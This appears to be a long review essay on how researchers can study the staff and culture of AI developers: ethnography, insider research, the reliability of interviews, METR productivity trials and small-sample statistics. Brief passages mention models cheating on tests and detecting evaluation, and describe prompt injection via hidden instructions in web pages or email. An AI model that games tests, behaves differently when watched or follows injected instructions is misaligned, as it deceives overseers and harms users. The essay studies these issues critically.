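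AI developers treat their technology as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on evaluating and limiting severe risks from their models. However, a nuclear weapon is meant to destroy, while severe harm from AI would usually result from an accident or misuse. MIT News reports that Livermore's scientists did not fear their weapons, whereas most of Field and colleagues' participants, including several at frontier developers, ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. A study of AI staff would have to explain how people keep working on something that worries them, a slightly different question from the one Gusterson answered.

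Routine testing is the most promising similarity, because Gusterson and Vaughan each found a culture at work in tests. AI developers test new models before release, and someone must decide whether a bad result is serious. The results can be harder to interpret than a damaged O-ring. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them. A model may therefore do well only because it recognized the test.

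Suppose a new model cheats on 2% of its test tasks. The team investigates, decides that its monitoring software will catch the cheating, and releases the model. Nothing bad happens. The next model cheats on 4% of tasks, and the team compares this with the 2% it accepted before, not the zero it originally expected. This would be normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. But if the team had tested the monitoring thoroughly and found that it worked, accepting 4% might be a sound decision. An outsider would need the team's records to tell which had happened.

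### Differences that make AI companies harder to study

AI workers change jobs often. Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) describes technology as an industry where most people stay in a company or role only briefly and "even short-term history is hard to access". Livermore's scientists were less free to leave, because they might be unable to show another employer what they had done. An ethnographer who spends two years studying an AI company could lose half the participants, though those who leave may speak more openly. Frequent moves could also make the profession a better subject of study than any one company. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers agreed partly because they had all trained as engineers.

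Unlike Livermore's scientists, many AI employees also own shares or options in their company. If they say its work is good for the world, they may be right, but they also gain financially from its success. A researcher could compare people who still hold shares with people who have sold them, or interview the same person before and after a sale. Kunda's study is a better model here than Gusterson's because Tech was a business, although shares have made some AI workers far richer than a typical engineer in the 1980s.

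Much of the work at AI companies takes place online, so an ethnographer in the office might see little more than people typing. To follow that work as Latour followed a sample from the bench to a graph, the ethnographer would need access to chat channels, shared documents and code review systems. These contain a more detailed record than Latour had, but the company controls it and can delete it.

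The lack of public records is the biggest obstacle to repeating Vaughan's study. NASA's staff valued record-keeping, and American freedom-of-information law covers the agency but not private companies. Vaughan also benefited from a commission that could demand every document about the boosters, make people testify in public and deposit the evidence in the National Archives. She says her research would not have happened otherwise. No public inquiry has yet opened an AI developer's records on this scale. A lawsuit or a congressional investigation might produce some of them, but lawyers would select the documents for their own purposes.

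Even a good official summary can mislead. Vaughan at first treated the commission's 250-page main volume as primary data, which she later considered a mistake. The volume reported that a NASA engineer had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. In the original memo, he had written that making no change to the design was unacceptable, and he later joined the team that carried out the changes he proposed. Readers of leaked messages from AI companies could make similar errors, because an employee who calls a model's risk "critical" might be giving a personal warning or using a rating from the company's safety policy.

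### Who has applied the idea to AI companies

Willison, a software developer, reports in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, has applied Vaughan's concept to AI companies. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as dependable although it is unpredictable and an attacker may have influenced it. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will follow them. Every month without a disaster makes relying on the output seem safer. Willison agrees and doubts that anyone will care until serious economic harm occurs.

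The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but it stretches Vaughan's concept. Willison describes organizations that ignore safety protocols or relax their standards, whereas Vaughan found that people at NASA followed the protocols conscientiously and still reached a bad decision. Stricter enforcement might help a company that ignores its rules, but it would have done little at NASA. Rehberger's evidence comes from products and public behavior, but to show normalization, a researcher would have to find employees who first recognized a danger and then officially reclassified it. Some companies may have released products without ever treating prompt injection as a reason to stop.

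### Studying a developer without entering its offices

Suppose an anthropologist wants to know how employees of a frontier AI developer come to see their work as right, but the company refuses access. She could follow Gusterson's example by moving to San Francisco and starting with one acquaintance at the company. She would ask for a life story and then for introductions, rent a room in a house with AI workers, and go to the talks, parties and discussion groups they attend. She would tell everyone she was doing research. Stevens and Vinson's experience suggests that many people would talk to her outside work even though their employer had refused access.

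After two years at an AI company, an ethnographer could know a great deal about its employees' moral beliefs. She might learn whether recruits arrive convinced that the company makes AI safer or adopt this view later, and from whom. She could find out what they don't tell their partners, which achievements earn respect, and whether running a difficult safety test helps a career as much as improving a model does. By seeing the same people before and after a release, she could notice worries that disappear once the model is out.

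A change of company policy would be especially informative. If the developer dropped a test it had once called essential, she could ask people who had defended the test what they now thought, and compare their answers with her earlier notes. Some might have seen new evidence, while others might have adjusted to a decision they couldn't influence. To learn what happened at an important meeting, she could interview several people who attended, as Gusterson did, and rely most on what people with different interests agreed on.

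She still couldn't learn how the model had performed on the test or whether managers had seen the full results. Her participants might not know either, and those who did might be breaking a contract if they told her. She would also miss employees who never go to such parties, perhaps because they have children or don't care about AI's risks. To correct for this, she could look for people through places such as churches, sports clubs or schools, much as Gusterson did in Livermore.

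## Researchers who study the company that employs them

Some of the most detailed research on AI workers comes from employees of the company being studied, or from guests the company lets in. Employees can attend meetings that an outside anthropologist can't. *In Defense of Being "Native"* (Brannick and Coghlan, 2007) defines insider research as research by full members of an organization "in and on their own organizations". People can be insiders to different degrees. While working as a lecturer at two colleges in the Middle East, Mercer (2007) studied how both appraised their staff, and was more of an insider at one than at the other.

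### Four arrangements

A company's own researchers may study its staff, which is insider research in the strict sense. Anthropic (2025) did this in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, and Microsoft did it in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*

Mixed teams of academics and company researchers usually study people at many firms. Holstein and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, did this, as did Ali and colleagues. Management scholars also study a single organization by pairing an outsider with one of its members. *Reflexive Impacts of Insider/Outsider Collaborative inquiry* lists examples going back to 1996.

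An academic can also take a job at the firm, as one of the two authors did for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019). Or a company can invite outsiders to shadow its teams without employing them, as one did for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*.

The 12-week ethnography in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* is a useful comparison. The researcher joined a team at a private university, so the study can't show how a company would have treated her notes or her paper.

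| Study | Researchers' position | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Passi and Barocas | One author worked at the company as a data scientist for six months | More than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes |
| *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | Invited academics | About 22 hours of observation and five formal interviews |
| *Key Considerations* | Member of a university team | About 71 hours of observation, interviews, messages and documents |
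| *What Makes a Great Co-Worker* | Microsoft staff and academics, two of them Microsoft interns | 22 interviews and 1,534 survey responses |
| Anthropic | Anthropic staff | 132 survey responses, 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding tool |

### How a good customer became a credit score

Passi and Barocas call their company DataVector. One of its subsidiaries, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these details to car dealers as "leads". In 2017 a project manager wanted the data science team to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

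The teams first defined a good lead as someone whom a dealer would finance. Since dealers had different standards, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the data scientists couldn't learn those standards, and the teams turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the teams redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The data scientists' models could barely predict whether a person's score was just above or just below 500, and the company halted the project.

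The two definitions would have affected borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated any bias in dealers' past decisions. The cutoff might have kept someone with a score of 480 from ever reaching a dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas report that the staff didn't explicitly debate these ethical consequences. The definition depended far more on the available data and the cost of buying more.

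An outside interviewer might have learned part of this story. The notes from June record the data scientists struggling with the cutoff, but the quotations about the early definitions come from interviews in November, after the project had ended. An outsider would still have had to know that the project existed. It never became a product, and companies have little reason to tell visitors about work they abandoned.

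### What a guest and a team member saw

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes an organization that wanted its whole staff to adopt responsible AI practices and enlisted researchers from Carnegie Mellon to help. Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a governance specialist worked with a data scientist. They weren't allowed to record, so they relied on notes.

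Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, at the project meetings the governance team was invited to. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. The researchers concluded that these practitioners lacked motivation. The researchers then built a system that writes "sticky stories", which are short stories about surprising harms a practitioner's own product might cause. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who saw sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary stories.

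The researchers' explanation is convenient for their hosts. The paper portrays the governance team as patient and supportive, and the data scientists as indifferent. But the researchers also report that project teams treated responsible AI as less important than client deadlines, which suggests that managers could have changed the behavior by changing the deadlines. Researchers may find it easier to criticize the staff they observe than the people who gave them access.

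In the university study, the researcher attended daily meetings and could read the team's emails and Slack messages. The team was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. It wanted to record real advice sessions but gave up because recording might have damaged lecturers' trust. Instead, 18 specialists typed replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced about 130 conversations. That was too few to train a model, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial conversations. Short of time, they evaluated only the trained model's answers and didn't check these conversations directly. A developer looking back on the project might not think to mention this, although it matters to anyone who relies on the chatbot.

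This researcher avoided taking charge of any task or decision, to keep some distance from the team. An employee can't always do that. The author who worked at DataVector led two of its projects, and Passi and Barocas don't report on either in this paper.

### Companies that survey their own staff

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker* surveyed a random sample of Microsoft employees, balanced by role, region and experience. The sample came from the company's own directory, which few outsiders could have used. Microsoft emailed 20,000 employees and received 2,146 responses, of which 1,534 were usable. The researchers wanted to know which qualities people value in human colleagues and in AI, and what colleagues owe each other when they share work made with AI. Of the 991 usable answers on the second subject, 64% said that people should read and verify AI output before passing it on. About 19% complained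 that colleagues who skipped this step left the work to the recipient.

The survey was anonymous, and some answers were blunt. One person said everyone "just dumps their work into" AI and added, "I do too, because they tell me to." In this and other quotations, "AI" appears in square brackets, apparently in place of a product's name. This follows the study's policy of removing identifying details, but it keeps readers from knowing whether a complaint is about software that Microsoft sells.

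Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their use of Claude, the company's AI model. On average, they said they used it in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Yet more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

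Staff were less cheerful in the interviews. One person described coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Some engineers feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's code, and some senior staff missed the questions that junior colleagues now ask Claude.

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its study. About half the respondents answered a general notice on internal chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people the team had messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong opinions about Claude may be overrepresented. Respondents also had to remember how they had worked a year before. The survey wasn't anonymous, since the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is for the respondent's name, and later ones are for their team and the date they joined. The company says employees may have exaggerated Claude's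 benefits as a result.

Anthropic also had evidence that an outsider would lack. It reports that the number of code changes each engineer completed per day rose by 67% when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code, its coding tool. This supports the claim that output grew, though a count of changes doesn't measure their value. The transcripts show that staff gave the tool harder tasks in August than in February, but not how much time it saved. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

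### What employment adds and what it puts at risk

Brannick and Coghlan see no inherent reason to object to insider research. They discuss it under four headings: access, what the researcher already knows, the double role of colleague and researcher, and the politics of the organization. The first two are mostly advantages. An employee doesn't need to persuade a gatekeeper to let her in, and she has tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. Vaughan took more than a year to find out what a "waiver" was at NASA, which a manager there could have told her on her first day.

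But insiders can overlook what is familiar to them. A builder who studied the AI laboratories Forsythe observed might have missed the same meetings and messages that her subjects left out. A team of insiders and outsiders can help if the outsiders ask about things the insiders take for granted.

Insiders may also find it easier to win trust. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker* defends studying a single company partly by saying that employees might be less candid with outsiders. That is plausible for questions about software, since a colleague knows the tools and has probably signed the same confidentiality agreement. It is less plausible for questions about managers, because a colleague might repeat something to the wrong person, while a stranger from a university can't affect anyone's promotion. The Microsoft and Anthropic studies can't settle this because neither compared inside interviewers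 with outside ones. A company could test it by randomly assigning volunteers to a colleague or an academic, who would ask the same questions about a sensitive subject.

Researchers who study their own employer face conflicts that an outsider doesn't. Suppose an employee who is interviewing colleagues learns that one of them skipped a required safety test. She has promised confidentiality as a researcher, but she may have a duty as an employee to report it. Her colleagues know this, and the ones with the most to hide may say very little or decline to take part.

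An employer can also influence research by choosing the questions. Anthropic asked its engineers how AI had changed their work. In this study, it didn't ask how managers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or what happens to people who object. The criticisms it published are real, but they carry little commercial risk, since an engineer who fears being replaced by Claude is also saying that Claude is good. Publishing complaints about a rushed safety review would be a harder test of the company's openness.

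Company researchers also have a career interest, since they depend on the employer for their salary and perhaps for shares, and may want to keep working with the managers they describe. Academics have career interests too. They need findings that journals will publish, and a study showing that a company's fairness reviews work quite well may attract less attention than one showing that they fail. These pressures may bias the two groups in opposite directions, so findings that both report are more credible.

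### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

Company researchers usually need their employer's approval to publish. In late 2020, this requirement led to a dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its Ethical AI team. She had written a paper with colleagues at Google and two linguists at the University of Washington, including Emily Bender. It warned about the energy use, biased training data and misleading fluency of ever larger language models, which mattered greatly to Google's business. The company told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

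Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, gave the company's account. He said the authors shared the paper internally only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for a response. The reviewers then found that it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her whom it had consulted in the review, and the company refused and accepted her resignation.

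Gebru says that Google fired her and that she didn't resign. By her account, Google ordered her to withdraw the paper without giving her a proper chance to discuss the objections. She had offered to agree on a leaving date if Google rejected her conditions, but it ended her employment immediately, while she was on vacation. Google cited an email in which she had criticized its treatment of women and minority staff. Several colleagues also disputed Dean's description of the review, saying that it normally checked for confidential information and that the company often approved papers at short notice.

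The two accounts of the resignation differ, but in both, Google objected to the paper's treatment of the research, not just to the release of trade secrets. An employer that can block papers on those grounds can keep unwelcome studies out of print, and outsiders who read only the published ones will get too favorable a picture. One dispute can't show how often this happens, but Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure as a warning, so it may have discouraged others from starting such work.

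The paper did appear, in March 2021. Bender and the other linguist didn't work for Google, and Gebru no longer did, so the company couldn't stop them. Outside co-authors therefore give a study some protection. That protection might have been much weaker if the paper had been based on interviews with Google's staff, because the company could have claimed the recordings and transcripts as its own.

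### What a company affiliation tells a reader

Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 87% have an academic author and about 20% have an author with an industry affiliation, so at least about 7% have both. Many mixed teams interview people at other firms, so the share of studies in which companies examined themselves is smaller than that 20%. An industry affiliation also does not prove that a study is biased.

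The other 80% aren't necessarily independent either. Google funded the survey of product managers by Smith and colleagues, for example. Passi and Barocas both gave Cornell University as their affiliation, although one of them had worked for the company they studied. Affiliations also change. Barocas has since moved to Microsoft Research and co-wrote the review. Wesley Deng, who was at Carnegie Mellon when he co-wrote *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, is also a co-author of the review.

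Deng and colleagues list authors' positions and funding among the limits of the studies they reviewed, but don't report whether the findings differ by affiliation. Their database of all 161 papers would let someone check. If papers by company authors mention weak support from managers much less often than papers by academics on similar firms, company approval or self-censorship would be one possible reason.

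### What to look for in a paper

Someone reading a study of a company by its own staff or guests can learn a good deal from the methods section and the acknowledgments. These are the details most worth looking for:

- Who could delay, change or stop the paper, and on what grounds. Passi and Barocas name their outside funders but don't say whether DataVector read the paper first.
- Whether an employer could find out who took part and what they said. This includes people whom colleagues might recognize from a published quotation.
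- Who chose the question, and which obvious questions are missing.
- Whether anyone independent reviewed the ethics of the study. Microsoft used its own board, while Anthropic doesn't mention one at all. A company's board may protect participants well, but it belongs to their employer.
- Whether the researchers compared what people said with records or observation, and whether an outsider could examine the same evidence.
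- Whether any finding could cost the company money or embarrass a senior manager. If none could, the company may simply be well run, but the reader should look at the other details more closely.

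## Whether interviews show what people do at work

Researchers inside and outside AI companies mostly learn about the staff by asking them questions. In *Talk Is Cheap*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue that this often leads to errors, because many of their colleagues treat what people say as evidence of what they do.

### The attitudinal fallacy

Their argument has three steps:

1. What people say about their attitudes and actions is often a poor guide to their conduct.
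2. Many researchers still draw conclusions about conduct from interviews and surveys, usually without checking them.
3. Those conclusions are therefore unsupported.

Jerolmack and Khan use the term attitudinal fallacy for "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". Situated behavior is what someone does in a particular setting, usually with other people involved. Suppose a product manager tells an interviewer that she would delay a launch if a model turned out to be biased, and the researcher reports that managers at her company put fairness first. The researcher knows only what she told a stranger when she had no launch to decide on.

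The classic evidence that what people say can differ from what they do comes from Richard LaPiere, who traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple in the 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was widespread. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask these places whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no and only one said yes.

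The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, so the experiment doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) also argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that people commonly misread the experiment. If an attitude is a tendency to act a certain way, the owners' attitude showed in how they treated the couple, and the questionnaire failed to measure it. Either way, someone who had only the letters would have been wrong about what happened at the front desk.

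Jerolmack and Khan also describe a newer experiment by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, in which employers sounded less prejudiced than they acted, the opposite of LaPiere's hotel owners. Judging by their survey answers, 61.7% of employers would have called back a Black applicant with a criminal record, but 14.7% did when such applicants applied. Because the error can run in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by discounting everything people say by a fixed amount.

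People can misreport what they do without lying. A sociologist in the 1950s concluded that factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings had unconsciously answered another question, such as how often they pictured themselves going. Americans report going to church about twice as often as they do. A question about how often a team tests its models for bias may get the same kind of answer, since everyone on the team knows they should test. A quarter of the people in Smith and colleagues' survey of product management reported audits, and the true share could well be lower.

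Jerolmack and Khan claim less than their title suggests. They accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and that polls predict voting fairly well. They want researchers either to limit their claims to what people say or to show that the kind of account they rely on matches what people do. The two experiments also tested what people said they would do, whereas people who work on responsible AI mostly tell interviewers about things that have already happened to them, which are usually easier to report accurately.

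### What interviews can find that observers miss

In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014), both experienced interviewers, replied that whether attitudes match behavior is too narrow a question. They think researchers should choose a method that suits what they want to know. Interviews are good for learning how people sort the world into categories, what they think makes someone a worthwhile person, and what they imagine or fear, little of which an observer can see.

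In her research on love, Swidler described imaginary situations to middle-class Americans and sometimes argued with their answers, because she wanted to learn the range of ideas they could draw on rather than their one "true" opinion. People thought about love quite differently when deciding whether to commit to someone than when keeping a relationship going.

An interviewer could ask engineers what would be a good enough reason to cancel a launch, then change the details. The answers would show which objections seem legitimate at that company, though they wouldn't predict what an engineer would do. An ethnographer could attend launch meetings for a year without hearing about the objections that people were afraid to raise.

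Lamont and Swidler also point out that people in the same meeting can be in very different situations. If a manager dismisses a worrying test result and two engineers stay silent, one may agree with the manager while the other needs the job to keep a visa. An observer would have to ask them why they were silent.

*Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020) summarizes another reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. Jerolmack and Khan accept this but deny that a researcher can infer any other action from talk. They are right, because an engineer may sincerely tell an interviewer that serious engineers care about safety and then skip a safety test the next day. Lamont and Swidler don't really dispute this, since their own claims are mostly about meanings.

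Interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories. In hindsight, a life seems to have had a direction that it didn't have at the time. This matters for studies that rely on former employees, because someone explaining why she left a company may link a canceled review, a new boss and a rushed launch that seemed unrelated when they happened.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomized trial by METR, which evaluates AI models, offers an unusually direct comparison between what people believed about their work and what researchers measured. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each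 one.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The developers noted these times themselves, and Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the developers' notes and 25% according to the recordings. The developers thus reported their working time accurately enough, but were wrong about how much time AI had saved. To judge the saving, they had to compare each task with a version they had never done. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed.

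The trial doesn't show how useful AI tools are in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that similar trials could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. The tools have also improved greatly since early 2025. But the finding about self-report is better supported, because METR's plausible range for these developers, 2% to 39% slower, is well away from the 20% time saving they reported.

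In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, although both results are consistent with no effect. It considers the data unreliable and the estimated time savings probably too low, because some developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

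In its second trial, METR learned by asking the developers that they had kept some tasks out of the study. Its records of time spent covered only submitted tasks, so they couldn't have shown which ones were missing. The developers' answers therefore exposed a fault in the measurement. In the first trial, a measurement had corrected what people said.

METR's later work has mostly tried to improve on these two methods. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded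 that both had overstated the gain.

It recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff. This might help, but managers who have approved large AI budgets may not be neutral either. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

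*METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task (2026)* describes a pilot in which every participant got the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks AI was best at. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and METR randomly assigned each of them a newer or an older AI model to use. People with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how fast anyone would have been without AI.

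METR's trials were about speed, but in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found a similar problem with how well people understood their tools. They watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools, meant to show how a model reaches its results, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed. If an interviewer had only asked whether the tools helped them understand their models, some might have sincerely said yes.

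### What an interviewee is in a position to know

Some of what AI workers tell interviewers can still be credible despite these findings. How credible a statement is depends on whether the speaker could have known whether it was true.

A fairness specialist can know directly that a manager overruled her, because the team launched the product without following her recommendation. She may misremember the date or the wording, but she is unlikely to be wrong about the outcome. Much of what Ali and colleagues' participants said about ignored advice is of this kind, so the attitudinal fallacy is a weak objection to it.

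The reason for the decision is less certain, even if the manager gave one. Jerolmack and Khan cite Alice Goffman's research on young men in Philadelphia who were wanted by the police. One man, "Mike", said a warrant had kept him from Parents' Day at his son's school. But he happily attended another school meeting after paying the fees he owed, and Goffman concluded that the unpaid fees had kept him away. Critics have since disputed parts of Goffman's research, but researchers can make the same kind of comparison at AI companies. If a team says it skips fairness tests because of launch dates but also skips them in quiet months, launch dates can't be the whole explanation.

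An ethics specialist can only estimate how often ethical concerns delay a launch. Suppose colleagues consult her on ten difficult launches a year and four of them are late. She may honestly say that delays are common, even though the company launched 50 other products that year without consulting her. A release manager who keeps the launch calendar could know the true figure, so researchers should report each interviewee's job.

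An interviewee can see what executives decide and hear what they say, but she can only infer whether they set up her team to make products safer or to get better publicity. Executives could describe their own motives, but they have reason to choose flattering ones. Her opinion is still worth recording, because someone who thinks the company cares only about publicity may see little point in risking her job by speaking up. A researcher would need evidence of her conduct to learn whether she actually keeps quiet.

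### Checking accounts against other evidence

Documents, repeated interviews and observation can each strengthen such claims, but researchers need to look for different things in each case.

| Claim | Documents | Repeated interviews | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager overruled me | The written recommendation and the reply | An account from the same week, compared with one from a year later | Attending the meeting |
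| Ethical concerns often delay launches | Planned and actual dates for every launch, with reasons | Questions each month about that month's launches | Following a random sample of launches |
| Executives only want good publicity | Messages they wrote while making the decision | Interviews before and after public attention fades | Seeing whether they pay for safeguards that outsiders will never hear about |

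Documents are most useful when they weren't written for the researcher. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. Of these, the existing material is the hardest for a company to tailor to a reviewer's questions. But an internal document may contain only the official reason for a decision, and a company can choose which documents to share.

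METR later combined several kinds of evidence on a larger scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other ways of analyzing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

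Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The records strengthened the conclusion for the people who saw them, but everyone else has to trust METR, much as readers of an interview study have to trust the researcher who chose the quotations.

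Repeated interviews need no access to company records, yet Lamont and Swidler note that few in-depth interviewers return to the same people. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows responsible AI work over time. If a researcher interviews a safety tester before a launch and again afterwards, the tester can't adjust the first account to fit what happened later. METR wants to survey its respondents again for a similar reason. The respondents predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI, and METR could compare this prediction with what they report then. The comparison would test their forecasts against their later reports, but it wouldn't show whether either figure is accurate.

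Observation is the best evidence of what people do, and it can reveal differences between people who sound alike in interviews. Jerolmack and Khan cite Annette Lareau's study of American families, in which working-class and middle-class mothers expressed similar ideas about raising children. At home, Lareau saw middle-class parents fill their children's days with organized activities, while working-class parents left their children much freer to decide how to spend their time. Two product teams that both say they care about fairness could differ just as much in practice.

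An observer still changes how people behave. For example, a team may take more care over a fairness review when a visitor is taking notes, though that extra care is harder to keep up for months than for an afternoon. Even after a long stay, the observer has to infer executives' motives, but some conduct would be strong evidence. If a company kept paying for an expensive safeguard that no customer, journalist or regulator knew about, a wish for good publicity would be unlikely to explain it.

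## What a small sample can show about a whole company

Even if the 25 or so people a researcher interviews at an AI company all describe their work accurately, its several thousand other employees may have had different experiences. The interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had 27 participants on average, often spread over several companies, so two or three people may have to represent a whole company. Whether that is enough depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

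### Estimating a share

In statistical generalization, a researcher measures something in a sample and infers how common it is in the population. This works if she selects people at random, because she can then use probability theory to calculate how far the sample's figure is likely to be from the population's. Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, calculates the sample size needed for a single yes-or-no question. To be 95% confident of coming within five percentage points of the true share, a researcher needs 385 people from a population of two million, or 278 from a population of 1,000, which would be more than a quarter of the employees at an AI company of that size. With 25 randomly chosen employees, the margin is about 20 points either way.

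Small, a sociologist, invents a student called Jane who wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. She picks 100 people at random from a telephone directory. Sixty hang up, 40 agree to an interview and 35 go through with it. Those 35 are the people polite and outgoing enough to spend two hours telling a stranger what they think, so Jane is wrong to call them a random sample. She can't correct for the bias because she knows nothing about the people who hung up.

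Researchers who study AI workers can seldom even start with a random selection, as Jane did, because companies don't give outsiders a staff directory. Microsoft's researchers did have one, but only about 11% of the employees they emailed responded. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein and colleagues asked contacts at more than 30 major companies to pass on an invitation to be interviewed. They distributed their survey in much the same way and also advertised it in online groups, so its 267 respondents are no more random a sample than the 35 interviewees. Of the survey respondents, 21% said their team gave fairness high priority, but the figure for the whole industry could be quite different.

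### The chance of hearing about a problem

Small samples are better for discovering that something happens than for measuring how often it happens. Suppose a share p of a company's staff has had a safety concern ignored. If a researcher picks n employees independently at random, the chance that she misses everyone affected is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that she meets at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10% and n is 25, that chance is about 93%.

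| Share of staff affected | Chance that 25 random interviewees include at least one of them | Chance that they include at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 73% |
| 5% | 72% | 36% |
| 1% | 22% | 3% |

Interviewers may hesitate to report a problem that only one person mentioned, so the chance of interviewing at least two people affected by it also matters. In 25 random interviews, that chance is only about a third for a problem that affects one employee in 20. Hearing nothing about a problem is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Even if one employee in ten has had a concern ignored, 25 random interviews will miss all of them about 7% of the time.

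Real interviewees aren't independent random picks. Suppose that everyone in one team out of ten has had a concern ignored, and no one in the other teams has. If a researcher finds her 25 interviewees by referral within five teams, she has in effect picked five teams. Her chance of finding the problem is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, instead of the 93% she would have with 25 independent random picks. It falls further if the people affected are afraid to take part or to mention what happened.

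Holstein and colleagues deliberately sought out teams that had received bad press, which made them far more likely to hear about fairness problems than if they had picked 35 practitioners at random. This was a sensible way to learn what such problems look like, but the interviews can't be used to estimate how many teams have them.

The formula also assumes that a researcher can count what she is looking for. *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori* criticizes statistical formulas for treating themes as countable instances. The criticism is weak for a plain event, such as a manager rejecting a written warning, but stronger for a feeling, such as that ethics work is only for show, because the researcher has to decide which remarks express it.

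### What 20 out of 25 leaves open

Percentages are even harder to interpret when some people decline to be interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 (80%) ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Nobody knows what the other 157 thought. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 agreed, to 97%, if all of them did.

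Neither extreme is likely, but a narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't take part. If they thought like the interviewees, the share across the company is also 80%. If only half of them shared the worry, it is about 54%. There is some reason to expect a figure below 80%, because people who take the subject seriously may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

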